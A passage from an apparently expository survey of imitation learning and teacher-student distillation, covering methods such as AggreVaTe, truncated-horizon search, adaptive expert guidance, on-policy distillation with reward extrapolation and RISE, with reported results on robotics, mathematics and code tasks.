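where π is the learner, π_E is the expert and the states sₜ are those the learner visits.

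To see why, suppose the learner acts for the first t steps and the expert for the rest. The total cost is the expert's when t = 0 and the learner's when t = T. Raising t by one gives the learner one action that the expert would have chosen, and the expert still chooses every action after it. The resulting change in cost is one term of the sum, and these changes add up to the difference between the learner's cost and the expert's.

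In the earlier example of carrying an object past a box, lifting the object saves 4 of the expert's 10 steps. If the learner later makes a clumsy movement that adds 1 step, it finishes in 10 − 4 + 1 = 7 steps. A learner outperforms its expert exactly when the gains from its better choices exceed the losses from its mistakes. An action-based imitation reward penalises both the lift and the clumsy movement, and may penalise the lift more if it differs further from the expert's action.

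AggreVaTe, Ross and Bagnell's cost-based version of DAgger, estimates these costs by experiment. The learner performs the task until a randomly chosen moment, tries some action, and hands control to the expert, which finishes the attempt. The program records the total cost from that moment on. It then trains a policy to choose actions with low recorded costs and repeats the process with the new policy. The result satisfies

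J(π) ≤ J(π_E) + T(ε_class + ε_regret)

plus a term that vanishes with further rounds. The average error ε_regret also shrinks as the rounds continue. *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning* (2018) defines ε_class as the gap between the expert and the best policy the learner can represent, measured by the expert's future cost in the states visited during training. This gap is negative if some available policy makes better choices than the expert in those states, and then the bound guarantees that the learner eventually beats the expert.

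If the cost is defined as the distance from the expert's action, AggreVaTe turns into DAgger. The expert then has a cost of zero by definition, so no learner can beat it. Even a learner that can ask unlimited questions about the expert's actions still needs information about costs. One class of methods treats all the actions an imperfect expert sometimes takes as equally good. If the expert chooses the right action 90% of the time, a learner using such a method may choose it less often. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, this learner's shortfall relative to the expert grows in proportion to the length of the task, however many questions it asks.

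A learner with several experts can compare how well each would do from a given state onward. For example, one controller may be good at grasping and another at carrying. *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles* (2020) improves on a baseline that follows the best expert in each state, which yields a policy at least as good as every expert in every state. *Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) adds the learner itself to the set of experts, so the learner can keep improving even when all the others are poor.

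### Looking further ahead

AggreVaTe evaluates only one departure from the expert at a time. Suppose the expert lowers the object and goes around the box if it takes over while the object is in the air. Lifting the object then brings the total to 12 steps instead of 10, so AggreVaTe rejects it. The shortcut reduces the total only if the learner both lifts the object and moves it over the box before the expert takes over.

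Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, therefore let the learner plan k steps of its own. It minimises

c₁ + γc₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹c_k + γᵏV_E(s_{k+1})

where cᵢ is the cost of the i-th step and V_E is an estimate of the expert's future cost from the state reached. This amounts to potential-based shaping with the expert's future cost as the potential, cut off after k steps. With k = 1 it is AggreVaTe, and with unlimited k it is ordinary reinforcement learning.

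Let ε be the largest difference between V_E and the lowest cost that any policy could achieve from the same state. Sun and colleagues constructed a task in which the one-step learner falls short of the best policy by about γε/(1 − γ). For a learner that looks k steps ahead, they proved that the shortfall is at most a constant times

γᵏε/(1 − γᵏ)

With γ = 0.95, the factor multiplying ε is 19 for a one-step horizon, 1.5 for ten steps and 0.08 for fifty. The learner therefore needs only a short horizon if the expert is good, but a longer one if the expert is poor. The proof assumes that a single policy can make the best k-step choice in every state, which a limited network may not be able to do.

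They tested this on simulated tasks such as swinging up a jointed pendulum and making a one-legged robot hop, with 25 training runs per method. The learner had no access to the expert, only an estimate of V_E learned from recordings of the expert. On the tasks with continuous actions, the learner had to look ahead by about 20 to 30% of the episode to perform well, and the one-step version learned very little. These comparisons with other learners support the claim that a longer horizon helps when the expert's costs are inaccurate, but they don't measure how often the learner beats the expert.

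### When the learner can't do what the expert does

The expert's future cost can also be a poor guide for a less capable learner. Ross and Bagnell give the example of a short, narrow road between two cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert takes the narrow road without trouble, but no policy the learner can represent stays on it. AggreVaTe sends the learner down the narrow road anyway, because it estimates costs as if the expert will take over.

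In *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher*, Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2015) proposed a remedy in which, after each trial action, the expert finishes the attempt with probability β and the learner finishes it otherwise. Suppose the penalty is 5 for the expert on the narrow road, 10 for anyone on the safe road, and 100 for the learner on the narrow road, because it falls. The narrow road's estimated penalty is 5 if the expert always finishes, but 52.5 if each finishes half the time, so in the second case the learner takes the safe road.

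Their main theorem bounds a sum of two terms by the learning error. The first term is β times the amount by which the learner's cost exceeds the expert's. The second is 1 − β times the improvement still available from changing one decision at a time, which is never negative. If the error is small and large improvements remain, the first term must be strongly negative, so the learner is already well ahead of the expert. Otherwise, the learner roughly matches the expert and has little to gain from changing any one decision. However, the error doesn't always vanish, and reaching a policy that no single change can improve may take a number of updates that grows as 2ᵀ, where T is the number of decisions. A task with 20 decisions could take about a million updates.

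Chang and colleagues tested the method on parsing, where a program decides for each word in a sentence which other word it depends on grammatically. They used an optimal teacher, a teacher that chose correctly only in obvious cases, and a teacher that picked any legal action. The table shows the percentage of words the learner attached correctly.

| Teacher | Teacher always finishes | Either finishes (β = 0.5) | Learner always finishes |
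|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Good only in obvious cases | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Arbitrary | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The results in the last column don't depend on the teacher, so the differences of up to 0.7 points there give an idea of the chance variation. With imperfect teachers, the middle column's advantage is much larger. A learner with an arbitrary teacher did almost as well as one with an optimal teacher because the program scored every finished attempt against the correct parse. This score serves as the task reward and allows the learner to surpass a bad teacher.

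### Deciding when to stop following the expert

If the reward for agreeing with the expert has a fixed weight, the agent keeps following the expert even after it has nothing left to learn. The fixed weight can also make the agent perform worse while the expert is still ahead. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) proves this with a task that has a safe route and a difficult one. For example, the safe route might succeed half the time for both, and the difficult one 90% of the time for the expert but only 10% for the agent. Copying the expert's choice of route then hurts the agent until it has also learned to handle the difficult one.

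A designer can set in advance when to switch. In *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023), the learner follows the teacher's cost estimates for a chosen number of rounds and then continues with ordinary reinforcement learning. In *TGRL* (2023), Shenfeld, Hong and colleagues instead adjust the teacher's weight during training. They compare the agent's performance with an estimate of how it would perform if it learned from the task reward alone, and raise the teacher's weight only if the teacher is helping.

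*Adaptive Expert Guidance for Efficient On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) splits control between the expert and the learner. Each episode is divided into blocks of 100 steps, and a random draw decides who acts in each block. The expert's share of the blocks rises when its blocks earn more reward than the learner's and falls when they earn less. In the expert's blocks, the learner also trains to imitate the expert's actions.

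Once the learner performs as well as the expert, this comparison gives no reason to change the expert's share, so Affinita and colleagues add a small penalty for using the expert. Without the penalty, the expert kept part of its share on 13 of 25 tasks in one benchmark, which held performance at the expert's level. With the penalty, the share fell to zero, and it did so sooner when the expert was worse.

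The method was compared with several others on 34 simulated tasks, with each method trained five times per task. Of the other methods, kickstarting is the closest to an action-based imitation reward, because it trains the learner to match the expert's actions in the learner's own states. However, it does this through the training loss rather than a reward, so the learner doesn't seek out states where agreement is easy. The scores are final returns as a fraction of the best method's return on each task.

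| Method | All 34 tasks | Nine gridworld tasks with sparse rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Learned share of control | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Expert begins each episode (jump-start) | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Cloning, then reinforcement learning | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Kickstarting | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcement learning without an expert | 0.67 | 0.34 |

The gridworld experts earned about 70% of the maximum return on average, and the other experts about 60% of the best method's return. The learners with the learned share therefore outperformed their experts on average, but Affinita and colleagues had deliberately made or chosen imperfect experts. Outside the gridworlds, even the learner without an expert scored between 0.73 and 0.90 on the different groups of tasks, so the expert mostly saved training time. In the gridworlds, the learner often could not succeed without the expert's guidance.

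An expert that always fails can be useful too. In another test, a point mass had to cross a slippery frozen lake full of holes. The expert planned the shortest route without allowing for the ice, and never reached the goal. The learner kept roughly to this route but stayed farther from the holes, and succeeded in 98.5% of attempts. Jump-start succeeded in 28% and kickstarting in 4%, while an agent without an expert never left the starting area.

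Results are less favourable when the expert is already strong. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026) compares five ways of using a controller that can be queried during training, none of which is an action-based imitation reward. The experiments used soft actor-critic, as in the human-robot gym, with 50 or 100 training runs per method and task.

| Task | Return without an expert | Range of the five methods |
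|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flying in a circle | −6,099 | 3,211 to 9,651 |
| Running robot | 667 | 739 to 818 |
| Connected water tanks | 243 | 237 to 250 |
| Glass furnace | 5,406 | 5,405 to 5,424 |

The experts for the first two tasks were weak but still helped the agents considerably. Berthelot and colleagues classify the experts for the tanks and the furnace as strong, but on these tasks no method improved on the unguided agent by more than about 3%. They conclude that no agent beat these two experts within a million steps. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with their own figures, in which the experts earned 98% and 80% of the unguided agent's return.

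No method was best on every task. An agent that adds a limited correction to the expert's action scored highest on the tank task and lowest on the aircraft task. When the expert is good, this agent matches it from the start and needs to make only small corrections. On the aircraft task, the expert's errors were larger than the permitted correction, so more training could not have fully corrected them.

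## Language models rewarded for matching a teacher

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is again the question plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. A stronger model, the *teacher*, can act as the expert. Training a weaker model, the *student*, on answers the teacher wrote is behaviour cloning, usually called supervised fine-tuning in this field. The training program can also query the teacher in any state the student reaches, as Thumm and colleagues did with their robot arm's controller.

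### On-policy distillation

In *on-policy distillation*, the student writes an answer, and the program then looks up how likely the teacher would have been to write each of its tokens. The reward for token y in state s is

log π_T(y | s) − log π(y | s)

where π_T is the teacher and π the student. If the teacher gives a token a probability of 50% and the student gives it 10%, the reward is log 5 ≈ 1.6, and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 1%, the reward is about −2.3, and training makes it less likely.

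As in DAgger, the student learns in states it has reached itself. In most implementations, each token is credited only with its own reward, not those of later tokens. The student therefore has no incentive to steer the text towards passages where agreement with the teacher is easy, unlike the car in Ross and Bagnell's example, which drives off a cliff because agreement is easy afterwards.

The average of this reward over the tokens the student might choose is never above zero. It reaches zero only if both models give every token the same probability, so a student that maximises it becomes a copy of the teacher.

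### Turning up the reward

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, showed how to change this. Let y now stand for a whole answer. On-policy distillation maximises the average of log π_T(y) − log π(y) over the student's own answers. Now take any third model as a *reference*, π_ref, such as the student before training. Subtracting log π_ref(y) from both terms leaves the difference unchanged:

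[log π_T(y) − log π_ref(y)] − [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)]

The first bracket rewards answers to which the teacher gives a higher probability than the reference model does. The second bracket averages to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard penalty for departing from the reference model. On-policy distillation is therefore reinforcement learning with the reward log(π_T/π_ref) and a KL penalty of equal weight. The optimal policy is the teacher, whichever reference model the designer chooses.

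Yang and colleagues then multiplied the reward by a factor λ. The student now maximises the average of

λ log π_T(y) + (1 − λ) log π_ref(y) − log π(y)

This has the same form as the original objective, with a blend of teacher and reference in the teacher's place. By the same argument, the best student equals that blend:

π(y) ∝ π_T(y)^λ × π_ref(y)^(1−λ)

A λ between 0 and 1 gives a student between the reference and the teacher. A λ above 1 continues past the teacher in the same direction, which Yang and colleagues call *reward extrapolation*. Suppose a question has two possible answers. The table gives the best student's probability of choosing the right one:

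| Reference | Teacher | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.25 | λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 60% | 50% | 60% | 65% | 69% |
| 60% | 40% | 50% | 40% | 35% | 31% |
| 80% | 60% | 71% | 60% | 54% | 48% |

Extrapolation exaggerates whatever changed between the reference and the teacher, including changes that made the teacher worse. In the last row, the teacher is usually right, but less often than the reference, so the student does worse than both.

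There is reason to expect improvement if the teacher was made by training the reference model with reinforcement learning. With a task reward r and a KL penalty of weight β, the ideal result of that training is π_T ∝ π_ref × exp(r/β). The reward log(π_T/π_ref) then equals r/β, apart from a constant for each question. Multiplying this reward by λ gives the policy that the same training would have produced with a penalty of β/λ. At λ = 1.25 the penalty is 20% weaker, which can't lower the average task reward. Real teachers fall short of this ideal, and Yang and colleagues trained theirs without a KL penalty, so the argument doesn't guarantee an improvement in their experiments.

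### Results in mathematics and code

They started with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and made two teachers by training copies of it with a reward for correct answers, one in mathematics and one in programming. They then trained the original model to match each teacher. The scores are average percentages over four mathematics competitions and three programming tests:

| Model | Mathematics | Code |
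|---|---|---|
| Student before training | 15.4 | 52.4 |
| Teacher for the subject | 46.0 | 61.2 |
| Student, λ = 1 | 46.5 | 60.8 |
| Student, λ = 1.25 | 48.0 | 62.1 |
| One student cloned from both teachers' answers | 44.3 | 60.8 |
| One student with both teachers, λ = 1.25 | 47.7 | 62.0 |

With λ = 1, the student roughly matched its teachers, as the theory predicts, and with λ = 1.25 it outperformed them. At λ = 1.5, training could become unstable and scores could fall. Yang and colleagues suggest that some tokens have a very high ratio of teacher to reference probability for reasons unrelated to quality, and that a large λ makes the student produce them too often.

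The student may have outscored its teachers because their training stopped too early. To test this, the team gave the mathematics teacher another 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which raised its score to 46.9, still below the student's 48.0. But with teachers trained for 1,200 steps, the student's lead in mathematics shrank from 2.0 points to 0.3, while its lead in code was 1.2 points, about the same as before. In mathematics, at least, extrapolation seems to have mostly produced gains that longer training would also have brought.

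A 4-billion-parameter student did not match its 30-billion-parameter teacher, which scored 59.7 in mathematics. The student scored 35.1 after cloning the teacher's answers, 42.6 after on-policy distillation and 45.3 with λ = 1.25. The formula for the best student assumes the student can represent any blend of the two models, which a much smaller network may not be able to do.

The choice of reference matters here too. If the reference is the small student's starting version, the ratio π_T/π_ref also reflects differences in size and general knowledge between the teacher and the student. Yang and colleagues got better results by using the teacher's earlier version as the reference, but developers often don't publish that version.

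### Which errors a student picks up

If the teacher is the optimum, a student should eventually copy the teacher's mistakes too. In *ErrOPD*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how quickly this happens by training teachers to make a specific error that their students almost never made. The task was to score eight items in a list, and the teachers ended the list after the seventh in about 20% of their outputs.

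One study compared two forms of on-policy distillation. In the *reverse-KL* form, which Yang and colleagues used, the student receives a reward for the tokens it chose. In the *forward-KL* form, the student also writes the text, but at every position it learns to predict a token drawn from the teacher. After 42 training steps, the forward form had raised the students' error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points across four families of models, while the reverse form had raised it by less than 0.05 points.

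The reverse form can only reward a token when the student writes it. Suppose the teacher makes the error with probability 0.2 and the student with probability 0.0007. A simplified calculation then puts the push towards the error at about 0.4 per visit in the forward form and 0.008, about 50 times smaller, in the reverse form. Li, Jiang and colleagues confirmed that this size matters by enlarging the reverse form's update at that one decision to match the forward form's, after which the students picked up the error. However, the simplified calculation did not predict the speed of learning.

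The reverse form delays such errors but doesn't reliably prevent them. When the team trained one student five times as long, it acquired the error in three of eight runs. Students that already made the error in only 0.1 to 0.3% of their outputs adopted it within 42 steps. A student can also acquire an error through a related habit. One student often continued past the end of the list, and while learning from the teacher to stop in time, it also learned to stop too early.

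Extrapolation amplified errors that the teacher made more often than the reference did, because it exaggerates the differences between the two. One student initially made such an error in 1.3% of its outputs. Ordinary distillation raised the rate to about 20%, the same as the teacher's. Setting λ = 1.4 raised it to almost 50%, compared with the blend formula's prediction of about 43%.

Li, Jiang and colleagues tested only errors, but the same mechanism might also slow the transfer of a good habit that the student almost never shows. If so, a student may fail to learn a teacher's best ideas because it never tries them.

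They also found that the benefit of extrapolation can depend on the length limit for answers. In a shorter training run of one of Yang and colleagues' mathematics experiments, a larger λ lowered accuracy with a limit of about 16,000 tokens and raised it with a limit of about 32,000. Extrapolation made answers longer, so the lower limit cut more of them off. Yang and colleagues had found gains at the lower limit, but they trained for longer. Their students' answers also grew longer as λ increased, so a student that beats its teacher this way may need more computation per answer.

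### Extrapolating from the model's own progress

A fixed teacher can only point in one direction. Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026), in *RISE*, instead construct a new teacher in every round of training from two versions of the same model. First, ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers turns an old version, π_old, into a new one, π_new. The teacher continues this change a little further:

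π_future(y | s) ∝ π_old(y | s)^(1−β) × π_new(y | s)^β

This is the same blend as before, with the old version as reference, the new version as teacher and β in place of λ. This β is unrelated to the penalty weight β above. The model then learns to match π_future on the answers it has already written, and the next round begins. In most experiments, β starts at 1.2 and falls to 1 by the end of training. A second variant extrapolates the network's parameters instead of its probabilities.

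| Model and task | Reinforcement learning alone | RISE, probabilities | RISE, parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 60.0 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 45.4 | 50.2 | 49.2 |
| OLMo3-7B, mathematics | 47.6 | 56.4 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, household tasks in a text game | 75.0 | 78.1 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, simulated online shopping | 63.3 | 68.0 | 74.2 |

On programming tasks, RISE learned faster but reached about the same final accuracy. It needed no extra answers, though training took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long.

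The task reward was essential. Without it, each round extrapolated only from the previous round's imitation, and within 60 steps accuracy on a mathematics test fell to 2.4% while the answers grew until they hit the length limit. Performance also suffered when Li, Yavuz and Joty skipped distillation and used the extrapolated parameters directly as the next model. The 8-billion-parameter model then scored 60.3, hardly better than with reinforcement learning alone.

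They also measured how far extrapolation can safely go, using saved versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter model. After 50 steps of ordinary training, β = 2 raised the model's score on a mathematics competition by 7.3 points, whereas after 100 steps it lowered the score by about 15 points. Early in training, the model still has far to go in roughly the direction it is moving, but later the same extrapolation overshoots.

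These gains are over ordinary reinforcement learning and don't involve an outside expert. Li, Yavuz and Joty didn't compare RISE with Yang and colleagues' method because, they said, it needs a stronger external model. But Yang and colleagues made their main teachers from the student itself, so a comparison would have been possible.

### Rewarding steps that resemble an expert's

On-policy distillation requires the teacher's probabilities, which a written solution doesn't contain. Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, used only the text. They took solutions to 1,000 difficult mathematics problems from the model DeepSeek R1 and split them into numbered steps. The student receives the problem and the expert's first few steps, thinks in private for as long as it likes, and writes the next step. Its reward is

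2M/T

where M is the length of the passages that match the expert's step and T is the combined length of both steps. If the expert's step has 100 characters, the student's has 80 and 60 of them match, the reward is 120/180 ≈ 0.67. The private thinking earns nothing, so the student can find its own way to the step. The method thus combines an action-based imitation reward with starting points from the expert's solution.

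They trained Qwen2.5-7B, which rarely solves such problems, and averaged its scores on competition mathematics:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| Cloning the expert's full reasoning | 16.6 |
| Reward for the correct final answer | 24.5 |
| The same, starting from partial solutions and working backwards | 26.6 |
| Similarity to the expert's whole solution | 25.9 |
| Similarity to each step | 27.6 |
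| Similarity to each step, then reward for the correct answer | 28.3 |

Cloning made the model worse, while both similarity rewards improved it. Step similarity's advantage over training from partial solutions is uncertain, because its individual scores average 26.9, not the reported 27.6. Its gain also depended on skipping problems where all the student's attempts earned nearly the same reward. Without this filter, step similarity scored 24.7, about the same as no training.

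In a second experiment, Deng and colleagues rewarded a programming model for commands that resembled those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When told which files to change, the trained model repaired 14.8% of real software faults, up from 5.8% before training. An earlier model cloned from expert recordings repaired 8.4%, but it had learned from different recordings, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The new model's success rate also remained far below that of its own recordings, which contained only successful repairs.

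Textual similarity is a crude measure of quality. "x > 1" and "1 < x" mean the same but match poorly, while a step with one wrong digit matches the correct step almost perfectly. The reward after the imitation stage can correct this because it depends only on the answer. The problem is smaller for short commands. *STAR* (2026) compares a model's calls to external tools with a reference action that takes the whole conversation into account. If the model already has the information, the reference is a direct answer, and a well-formed but unnecessary call receives zero reward.

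Other methods train a second network, the critic, to judge whether an answer resembles an expert's. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), a student earns reward when the critic can't distinguish its answers from the expert's. This suits questions whose answers no program can check, but the critic may learn to recognise the expert's style. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore gives the critic good examples written by the student and bad examples made by inserting errors into the expert's text, so that style no longer reveals which examples are good. A student's example counts as good if it reaches the expert's answer, so an expert's wrong answer would still mislead the critic.

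### Does cloning generalise worse?

A student can match its teacher on familiar questions and still fail when the task changes. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* with a card game in which a model combines four numbers to make 24. In training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. The test instructions changed their values to 11, 12 and 13. In a second task, navigating a city, the model learned to give compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right" instead.

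| Text version of the task | Before further training | After more cloning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards with new values | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Navigation with new commands, correct steps | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |

Reinforcement learning itself started from a cloned model, because cloning taught the model to answer in a usable format.

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure in models trained to solve Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". When new instructions asked for the numbers 1 to 4, the clones kept writing the old words. When the old words were still accepted, the clones scored almost as well as before. The researchers found that the clones had learned to ignore the instructions because they never changed during training.

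The remedy was to use different command words in every training example. Adding written reasoning to the examples also helped with harder puzzles. With both changes, the clones matched or outperformed reinforcement learning on the two games tested.

Training time also matters. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, cloned long solutions to about 20,000 mathematics problems. After one pass through the data, a 14-billion-parameter model was better at mathematics, little better at other tasks, and worse at following instructions. After eight passes, its score had risen from 44.1% to 63.3% on a science test and from 37.5% to 55.1% on a programming test. Cloning poor solutions lowered both scores, and weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without its benefits. Even the successful clones became more likely to comply with harmful requests.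 Ren and colleagues didn't compare the clones with models trained by reinforcement learning, so their results show only that cloning can generalise.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made that comparison with equal amounts of data in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. Reinforcement learning produces several answers to each question, whereas a clone is often trained on only one. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on 12 tasks in other areas, such as science and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8. Clones trained on one correct answer per question scored lower.

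When the clones were trained on about 138,000 answers, as many as reinforcement learning had used, they generalised about as well as reinforcement learning did. Roughly 98,000 of these answers were wrong, but including them helped, perhaps because many contained correct intermediate steps. The larger datasets also included more of the rarely used solution methods, which the clones then applied to other subjects.

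The best clone learned 90% of its answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning and 10% from Qwen3-14B, and it generalised better than the reinforcement-learning model. With a different base model, the best mixture was half and half, and the clone led by only 0.1 points (42.6 against 42.5). A clone of Qwen3-14B alone scored 39.7 with that base model. The strongest clones depended on an expert that reinforcement learning had already improved. This was also true of Lin and colleagues' clones, whose written reasoning came from a model trained by reinforcement learning on the same games.
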